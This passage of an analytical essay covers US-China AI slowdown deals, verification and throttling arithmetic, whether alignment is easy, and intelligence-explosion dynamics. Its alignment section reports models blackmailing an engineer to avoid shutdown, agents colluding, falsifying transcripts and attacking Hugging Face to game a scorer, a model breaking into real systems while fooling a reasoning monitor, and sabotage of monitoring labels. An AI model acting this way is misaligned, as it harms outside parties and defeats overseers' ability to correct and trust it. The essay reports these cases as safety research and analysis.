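Eli Lifland gave the most detailed reply a day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and has modeled how much each kind of slowdown would delay it. The table gives the model's median estimates, along with Larsen and Dean's earlier estimate for a cap on research compute.

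| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | about a year before an intelligence explosion |

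The uncertainty is wide, and Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. Even so, the estimates contrast sharply with Amodei's "very substantial" because the two men are measuring different things. A six-week delay may cost Anthropic six weeks of sales from its next model, which is a lot in a close commercial race. But the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives, presumably because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use those improvements in the delayed run. The better argument for the delay is the security work, which protects Anthropic's lead regardless of when the next model comes out.

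Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and he prefers compute caps to capability thresholds. A threshold requires someone to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to train or use, and he thinks disputes over such judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would still give the government the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

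Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small", and he says little in the second essay about international agreements. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

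The arithmetic supports him. If a rival keeps its pace, a leader can fall behind its own schedule by no more than its lead before the rival draws level. If a share *k* of the rival's progress comes from copying, a lead of *L* months allows a total delay of

*L* / (1 − *k*).

An eight-month lead therefore allows eight months of delay if China copies nothing, 16 months if half its progress comes from copying, and 32 months if three quarters does. The American advantage in compute might extend the delay, but it would reach "many years" only under very favourable assumptions. Slowing down without China could be enough if Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but not if Lifland is right.

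Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race regardless, American developers should resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead, and should try to slow China down.

Whether that opening pause is wise depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a coordination game, giving up some of the American lead may provide the sign of good faith that is missing, but in a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the time to catch up. A short pause is a fairly low-risk way to find out, since the United States would lose at most one month of its lead for each month of the pause. The loss could become large if American leaders can't tell that the talks are going nowhere and keep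 extending the pause.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. The answer depends partly on China's aims, and there is still little evidence that its government wants to reach superintelligence first.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that talk of a race between two governments for decisive power went well beyond the evidence about China and could help cause such a race. His argument agrees with the conclusions that Mateusz and Rendall and colleagues reached separately.

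Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. These statements show that at least some people in China are trying to build AGI, but not that the state has adopted the goal or will supply the chips for it. Executives anywhere who want investment and talent also have reason to talk this way.

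JPMorgan's analysts, whom Qi quotes, wrote that China was "competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution", and that its newest models were free to download. The free releases also suggest that China's government does not expect the best AI to give its owner control of the world, because if it did, it would probably not let companies give their models to everyone. But a country that is behind loses little by giving its models away and may take revenue from its rivals. China could also stop when its models became more dangerous or more valuable, so a sudden end to open releases would be worth watching for.

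It seems more likely than not that Beijing is not currently racing to superintelligence. This makes a slowdown less risky than Johnson suggested, but it is only weak support for a long one, because Beijing's intentions can change within months. Seeing American AI do most of its own research might change them. If China isn't racing yet, the best time to negotiate is before it starts, when it would not have to abandon an existing plan.

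### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged both governments to discuss a slowdown. More modestly, it suggested that they find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, thought a mutual slowdown "should be easy" because Chinese developers would see the same problems.

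The visit led the two governments to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encourage further cooperation, smaller steps that Amodei applauds in his second essay. A hotline is useful if an AI system gets loose or if one country mistakes an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent announced an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

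Within the United States, Amodei writes, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps across the AI industry similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Two of the laws he asks for in November, on evaluators and on testing, would go further and make such steps compulsory. By the end of November, the United States and China had a way to talk about accidents but had not agreed to limit the speed of AI development.

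### How inspectors could check a slowdown

An agreement to slow down is worth little if either side can secretly ignore it. josefely covers both unilateral methods for checking compliance, which a country can use without its rival's help, and bilateral methods, which need the rival's cooperation.

Satellites are the obvious way to monitor compliance unilaterally. In Epoch AI's satellite-based estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, the top of the range was about four times the bottom. Satellite images are good enough to find a big site, but estimates based on them are far too rough to tell whether a company is obeying a 15% cap. They also can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

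For that, inspectors have to go inside. They could count chips and compare the total with what the factories have made and sold, read the records of how a company divides its computing time, and interview staff. How far inside they need to go depends on the rule:

- **A ban on large training runs** is the easiest to check, since a large run keeps many thousands of chips busy together for weeks.
- **A cap on research compute** requires access to the company's records, because research and customer service use the same chips.
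- **A waiting period** requires knowledge of when a company finished a model and which model its researchers have used since. Only somebody with access like an employee's could know.
- **A capability threshold** requires tests of unreleased models, and both countries have to accept the results.

Amodei's preferred rules are among the hardest to extend to China because American and Chinese companies would each have to let outsiders see their most valuable secrets. However, the inspectors could come from a neutral body or report only whether a company had broken a rule.

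Verification would also have to be stricter on the American side than many Americans might expect. Suppose that inspectors can account for 90% of each country's compute, and that the United States has nine times as much as China, the ratio Parrack uses. The unaccounted compute in China would equal about 1% of American compute, while the unaccounted compute in the United States would equal 90% of China's total. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to ask for stricter inspections than an American would.

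Neither side needs to catch every violation at once. If one country secretly works at full speed while the other works at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, the cheat gains (1 − *s*) months for each month it goes undetected. A country that can afford to lose *m* months has to detect the cheating within

*m* / (1 − *s*)

months. At half speed, a country that can afford to lose four months has eight months to notice. If AI later made research three times as fast in both countries, it would have less than three. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag makes cheating more attractive, so it would be much better to build an inspection system before an intelligence explosion than during one.

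### Trading throttling for pacing

Inspectors can report a violation, but someone must then penalize it, and China first needs a reason to sign. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein start from the premise that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to hold back China's AI, which they call throttling, to get a deal that slows both countries.

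The tools for this already exist in part. The United States could sell China fewer chips, stop Chinese companies from renting American compute, and make American models harder to distill. To see how the bargain might work, suppose that the American lead is eight months, that China copies nothing, and that these measures would cut China's pace by a quarter. The table shows four possible results after two years, with the lead measured in months of progress at today's pace.

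| What happens for two years | American lead at the end |
|---|---|
| No deal and no throttling | 8 months |
| No deal, and the United States throttles China | 14 months |
| Both countries slow to half speed | 8 months |
| The United States slows to half speed and China to three quarters | 2 months |

Without the threat, a deal in which both countries go at half speed leaves China as far behind as it would have been anyway. China gains some safety but gives up its freedom to try to catch up. With the threat, refusing the deal means falling 14 months behind, which makes the same offer much more attractive. A deal that lets China narrow the gap would be better still for China, and it is the only one of the four that is consistent with Salib's premise. Under that deal, the United States would give up six months of its lead in exchange for safety.

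The same threat could help enforce the deal. If both countries agreed to work at half speed and China cheated by working at full speed for six months, it would gain three months of progress. If it were caught, two years of throttling would set it back six months. Cheating would benefit China only if the chance of getting caught were below one half, even if it kept what it gained, so moderately good inspections would be enough to deter it.

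This bargain relies on a threat, which only works if China can avoid the punishment by agreeing. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while the two countries coordinate. If China expects to face the full controls whether or not it signs, it gains nothing by signing. American negotiators would therefore have to promise to relax some controls, or at least not to add new ones. More chips would help Chinese developers do legitimate work, but would also make a secret project larger, so each concession on chips raises the standard that inspections have to meet.

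China could make threats too, because it dominates the refining of rare earth minerals that American industry needs. Throttling might also lead it to invest more in its own chips or try to sabotage American projects. The estimate that throttling would cut China's pace by a quarter is only an assumption. If the true figure were a twentieth, two years of throttling would set China back little more than a month, and it could gain overall by cheating for six months even if it knew it would be caught.

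Enforcement against the United States is harder still. China cannot cut American developers off from most of the chips they use, so it has no punishment as strong as the one Salib proposes against China. It would have to rely more on detecting American cheating early, while it still had time to speed up again. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit might be a start, but they do not answer to China, which would need some way to be sure of learning what they found.

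## Whether alignment could turn out to be easy

Amodei and Lifland want slowdowns of different lengths because they disagree about how hard alignment is. If it turned out to be easy enough, neither slowdown would be necessary, and a country could race and still end up with AI that obeys it. But people who call alignment easy can mean at least three things:

- **Current methods are enough.** Developers go on training models as they do now, and the models stay aligned all the way to superintelligence. Safety work then needs almost no extra time.
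- **Modest extra work is enough.** Current methods leave serious faults, but researchers can fix them in months or a year or two. A country with a clear lead could afford that, while a country level with its rival might not.
- **AI can do the rest.** People cannot work out how to align superintelligence in time, but they can align systems that are good enough to do the research for them. Racing is then safe only if safety research speeds up as much as it needs to.

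Evidence for one of these views can count against another. When a developer quickly fixes a dangerous fault, the fix supports the view that modest extra work is enough, but the fault shows that the earlier methods were inadequate.

### The optimists' case

"AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is an early statement of the optimistic view and puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied to it at length (Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). Much of the essay's argument compares AI with humans, whom nobody can control very precisely. Belrose and Pope argued that a developer can adjust a model's internal connections directly, decide everything it sees, and repeat an experiment as many times as needed, resetting the model's memory each time. Belrose added in the discussion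 under Byrnes's reply that developers can also cut a model's reasoning short or return the model to an earlier state. Belrose and Pope also thought each generation of controllable AI could help control the next, "even to very high levels of capability".

In a separate essay, Pope had argued against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its goals diverge from human values. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. The scenario draws on an analogy with human evolution. The researcher Sam Marks, who disagreed with Belrose and Pope on much else, agreed that evolution is often a misleading guide to how AI training works.

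Marks worried mainly that training rewards what looks good to the people judging it, which may differ from what they want. If a model is rewarded whenever a user presses a thumbs-up button, it might come to value either the user's happiness or the button press, and its behaviour in training will not show which as long as the two always go together. He also pointed out that training can only reinforce successful deception once a model is clever enough to deceive well, so the problem might appear suddenly, after years without any sign of it in weaker models.

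Byrnes doubted that the argument would carry over from language models to AI that keeps learning while people use it, because tests only show how the system behaves before it learns anything new. Belrose answered that developers can let a system learn during the tests. Byrnes's other objection is harder to answer. Even if somebody finds an easy way to align AI, other people may not use it, because the obvious way to make money or win a war is to build an AI strongly motivated to achieve that. A government afraid of losing a race has a reason to build one.

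Optimists about alignment have better evidence now than in 2023. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who writes as evhub, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" (evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would, he would probably choose Claude. But this does not reassure him about the future.

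### Training a model to explain its choices

The strongest recent result suggesting that alignment could be easy comes from an attempt to fix a known fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did terrible things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and had not taught the models how to behave when they could act on their own.

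They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved across three tests, which offered it the chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
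| More examples with reasoning about ethics | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about zero |

Training Claude on advice worked best, although it resembled the tests least. The user faced the dilemma, and Claude only had to say what the user should do and why. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why).

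More worryingly, training on examples close to the tests improved scores on those tests but not on separate, broader audits, so it could hide a fault without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives another reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's scores. The model scored 0% misaligned on Anthropic's tests, but it had recognised that they were tests.

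Kutasov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by experimenting on models that had finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the blackmail test. Their result is good evidence that modest extra work can remove a serious fault, and that the right kind of training carries over to situations unlike those in the training. It is weaker evidence that developers will know which faults to look for.

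### The agent incidents of 2026

Two months after that paper appeared, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traced much of this behavior to tasks that no agent could solve honestly, which the benchmark's designers had included by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to evade.

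The agents were after a passing score, which their task rewarded, not power for its own sake. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An optimist could fairly call this a familiar fault in how developers set and reward tasks. But the agents pursued the score on a scale nobody had planned for. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained small falsifications. A person reading those transcripts would have seen the same false entries as the scorer.

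The investigation has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They studied one week of activity and did not examine the earlier incidents during training, so their report is better at explaining what the agents under investigation were trying to do than why OpenAI's training produced agents like these. OpenAI was not unusual, since The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

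Anthropic found four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

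To find out whether that explained the attack, Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the episode with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way that let it carry on with the task, and had been reckless about the consequences.

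The assessment found that the models never tried to hide what they had done, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal of their own. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. More alignment exercises in training also reduced biased reasoning. These findings are encouraging because they suggest that work on the fault can reduce it. But 30% is still a high rate, and Anthropic's tests before release had not detected the problem. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation also convinced the monitor.

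Both companies' first explanations turned out to be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI initially reported that its agents' goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions. Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation, and withdrew that claim about two months later. If experts with full access can misjudge why a model misbehaved, a developer in a hurry could easily fix the wrong problem.

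In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*). Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the success of the advice training, since some methods can generalize well even if most do not. But developers have to find out which ones do by experiment, which takes time.

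### From today's models to superintelligence

Experiments on today's models can show which faults current methods leave and how much work it takes to remove them. They can also show whether training carries over to unfamiliar situations, as long as people can still judge what good behaviour would be. People may be unable to judge this for a superintelligence. If an AI proposed a design that no engineer could understand, its developers could not tell whether to reward it for a good design or penalise it for a treacherous one.

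Even some people who want to race accept that training based on human judgement will not scale to superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He noted that AI companies already had to pay expert programmers to rate a chatbot's code, and expected that even the best experts would soon not be good enough. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post on alignment research, notes that people who are optimistic about monitoring typically expect it to break down once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, and several methods could fail at about the same time, possibly before AI is better than people at most things.

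Many safety methods depend on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and this kind of monitoring is already getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers may be able to replace these methods by inspecting a model's internal activity directly, which Lindsey's team is now working on.

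The many millions of ordinary conversations in which models behave well are evidence that alignment is easy, but they are weaker evidence than incidents of bad behaviour, because much of that good behaviour would be expected even if alignment were hard. Someone might think that aligning superintelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that models at today's level have a 90% chance of behaving well if it is easy and a 60% chance if it is hard. Good behaviour should then raise their estimate that alignment is easy from 50% to 60%, while seriously bad behaviour should lower it to 20%. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks early models might behave well even if later ones will not should reason in roughly this way.

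Hubinger's views fit this pattern. In September 2026, less than a year after he praised current models, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and he saw no clear sign that one was on the way (quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith 2026). A large survey of AI researchers published in 2024, which Smith also cites, found a median estimate of a 5% to 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That is at least five times Belrose and Pope's figure, although most of those researchers do not specialise in safety. This evidence does not rule out that alignment is easy, but it makes the confidence that a race would require hard to defend.

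### AI systems as alignment researchers

If people do not have a plan for alignment, AI might produce one. Anthropic tested this in 2026 by letting Claude work alone on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery. For each, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a smaller model with it and measured the result. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

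On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, so the comparison overstates Claude's advantage. The best human proposal was also far better than the average, and Claude's best method beat it by only 20%.

In a further experiment, closer to what the optimists have in mind, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the finished Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's usual training. The weaker model nearly matched the company's own work on the stronger one, at least on these tests, and used a tiny fraction of the usual training data.

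However, these tasks came with scores. A model can try 150 methods and keep the best only if something measures which one is best. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests are only proxies for misalignment in the real world, and it did not check whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks. The monitor also caught attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts. That is a small share, but the Hugging Face attack shows what agents may do when they pursue a score more than what it is supposed to measure. In alignment research, cheating could make a dangerous model appear safe.

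An AI doing alignment research might also do bad work on purpose if it is not aligned. Anthropic's alignment researchers have published a way to test safeguards against this. They have also published case studies in which models from several companies sabotaged code or falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

In a 2023 comment on Byrnes's essay, Greenblatt wrote that Belrose and Pope's argument about a chain of AI generations works if each generation can make the next one truly trustworthy. If people merely guard each generation well enough to get useful work out of it, the chain may break at the first task that nobody can check. He was moderately optimistic about using AI of roughly human ability to improve safety, but he wanted a delay of one to three years at the critical point. He also warned that the next step might take as much work as the 300 best safety researchers could do in 500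 years, or 150,000 researcher-years. A hundred thousand equally good AI researchers could do that in 18 months, but only if they could divide the work neatly and someone could tell whether the answer was right.

### Whether fast progress makes alignment harder

Scott Alexander's objection in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* links how hard alignment is to whether the race's winner would dominate, because a sudden jump in capability would make AI decisive and also leave developers no chance to correct its errors.

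One reply is that AI would speed up safety research too. If AI does ten years of capability research and ten years of safety research in one year, each new level of capability gets as much safety work as before. We could then infer little about the danger from calendar time alone.

The reply works only as far as AI can speed up the whole of safety research. Some of it may depend on people who review results and decide whether to trust them, or on watching how a system behaves in the world over months. Let *f* be the share of safety work that AI cannot speed up, and let AI make everything else *a* times as fast. Work that would once have taken 12 months then takes

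12 × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*a*)

months. Suppose that *a* is 10, and that a year's worth of capability progress used to need a year of safety work alongside it. The capability progress now takes 1.2 months, and a developer that wants to finish the safety work has to wait for the rest:

| Share of safety work that AI cannot speed up | Time for the safety work | Extra wait | What an equally fast rival gains, in months of progress at the old pace |
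|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 months | None | None |
| 5% | 1.7 months | 0.5 months | 5 |
| 20% | 3.4 months | 2.2 months | 22 |
| 50% | 6.6 months | 5.4 months | 54 |

Even a small share of slow work in alignment research is enough to put a developer who waits for it at a serious disadvantage. More AI researchers would not help much, because they could speed up only the part that AI already does quickly. Capability research also has slow parts, such as waiting for training runs to finish, which would narrow the gap between the two. But success in capability research is usually easy to measure. A developer can tell within hours whether a new method makes a model faster, whereas nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a model would behave well if it had real power.

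Competition weakens the reply further. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the 2023 discussion, argued that aligned AI systems can solve alignment in time only if people keep other AI systems from working on anything else. Greenblatt disagreed, because finding a lasting solution to alignment might take less research than building an uncontrollable AI. Nesov replied that safety work has to stop falling behind other AI work, and that speeding up both does not obviously help with that. Greenblatt may be right, but nobody knows how much research either would take, and developers in a race assign their AI researchers to the work that brings the most advantage.

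Alexander's link therefore holds, but in a weaker form than he gives it. Very fast progress makes it more likely both that a lead will matter and that safety work will fall behind. But without an overnight jump, AI researchers could make good use of even a short interval between versions, as long as the developer doesn't skip it.

This changes the probability of the one case in which racing looks best, where AI is decisive and alignment is easy. Suppose decisive AI and easy alignment each have a probability of 50%. If they were independent, the probability of both would be 25%. If alignment were easy in only a fifth of the cases where AI is decisive, the probability of both would fall to 10%, and the probability of decisive AI that is hard to align would rise from 25% to 40%.

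## How a lead in AI could become decisive power

A country with the best AI model, even one that obeyed it, could dominate the world only by turning a lead of several months into power over countries with their own armies, industries and nuclear weapons. In the usual account, AI that does AI research first widens the lead. The better AI then makes the leader's economy far larger than any other country's, and new technology finally gives its armed forces an advantage nobody can resist. A country might also skip the economic growth and go straight from research to weapons.

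### When research speeds itself up

The first step relies on the same feedback loop as an intelligence explosion. But discoveries tend to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, so the loop can fade out as well as accelerate.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what decides between the two. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI researchers, meaning how much research they do with a given amount of compute. If compute stays fixed and AI does all the research, a common economic model gives

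yearly improvement in *A* = *k* × *A*ʳ, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Here *k* sets the overall pace. *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and is at most 1 because a team twice as large duplicates some of its work. *β* measures how quickly further discoveries get harder. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, which makes *r* greater than 1.

If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the next takes 5.2 and the one after that 4.5, and in theory an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than four years. If *β* were 0.8 instead, *r* would be 0.8 and each doubling would take longer than the last, with the first three taking 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months. A modest difference in how fast ideas run out can therefore determine whether progress explodes or slows down, and nobody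 can measure *λ* or *β* precisely.

Ord doubts that efficiency could shoot towards infinity, because each cycle of improvement takes time. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but improving the first stage of training takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. AI could shorten these times, but probably not to nearly zero. He thinks research could plausibly speed up until it ran at the pace of machines, continue at that very fast but steady rate, and eventually level off.

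A race can become lopsided without infinite growth. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, six months would bring five years of ordinary progress. Suppose that two countries are on the same path, six months apart, and that research becomes ten times as fast once AI reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and works at the higher speed for six months before the follower gets there. By then the leader is five years of ordinary progress ahead.

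The lead is still six months in calendar time, however, because the follower can now also make those 60 months' worth of progress in six months. Faster research makes each month of the lead more valuable but doesn't make the lead longer. To gain lasting power this way, the leader would have to use its advantage within those six months or find a way to hold the follower back.

A tenfold speed-up would also be hard to achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. Ord's equation covers only efficiency and assumes that AI can do every task. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work. A shortage of compute for experiments or of training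 data could also slow the loop, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out.

The follower may share in the acceleration. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole field's progress feed on itself even when no single developer's progress does. Such an explosion would speed everyone up but do much less to widen the lead.

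### How much AI speeds up research today

The best evidence of a speed-up so far is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the main index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

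The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level.

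A test at Epoch AI gave a much less impressive result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models overstated their results.

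These results are compatible, because METR studied a company where people and AI work together, whereas Owen and Bye tested whether AI could come up with a new method by itself. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar divide. Agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but its two case studies suggest that they cannot yet do open-ended research. Automating the easily verified tasks can make a company much faster, but if people still have to do the open-ended research, their speed limits the gain.

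One training method is a very small sample, and a later model might invent a better method. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. So a doubled pace is plausible now, and a faster one may follow, but the evidence does not show that AI research can already run without people. At twice the usual speed, an eight-month lead is worth 16 months of ordinary progress. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the five years in the example above, and the pace would have to increase another fivefold to reach ten times the old rate.

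Watching the growth trend may not reveal early whether a lead will become decisive. Ord shows that growth measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the feedback loop behaves later. A government that waits for proof might not get it in time, and one that sees a few quarters of acceleration could easily read too much into them.

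### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Better AI could strengthen a country's economy as well as its research. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leading country could become rich enough to dominate all the others without attacking any of them.

Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, about the present American share, and AI lets its economy grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would produce 90% of world output after about 14 years. To get there, the ratio of its output to everyone else's has to rise 27-fold, from 1:3 to 9:1, and each year multiplies that ratio by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. The table shows how much this time depends on the gap in growth rates.

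| Growth in the leading country | Growth elsewhere | Years until it has half of world output | Years until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 30% | 10% | 7 | 20 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 6.8% | 3% | 30 | 91 |

The last row uses a RAND estimate that yearly growth would average 3.8 percentage points higher if AI could replace workers completely than if it only assisted them. RAND's analysts describe their results as an upper bound. If only the leader had AI that could replace workers, it would still need most of a century to reach 90%. Growth of 30% would double the economy about every two and a half years, and no large country has ever come close to growing that fast. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth greatly.

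Keeping everyone else at 3% growth for 14 years would be just as hard. If the rest of the world also began growing at 30% after eight months, the leader's share would rise only from 25% to 28%. The leader would need a head start of nearly five years to reach half. The current lead in models is therefore far too short to make a country dominant in this way, unless that country can stop others from using the technology.

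Forethought's main argument relies on self-reinforcing growth. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output, and a larger economy may then grow faster than a smaller one. In a simple example, two blocs have equally good technology and do not trade with each other. One has 60% of world output and the other has 40%. Each grows at a rate proportional to its size, starting at 30% a year for the larger bloc and 20% for the smaller. After three years, the larger bloc's output is 10 times its starting level and the smaller bloc's is 2.5 times, so the larger bloc has 86% of the total.

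By the same logic, if the leader had a quarter of the world economy and everyone else traded together, they would be the larger bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that the leader needs to start with more than half of world output. It thinks the United States might get there, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

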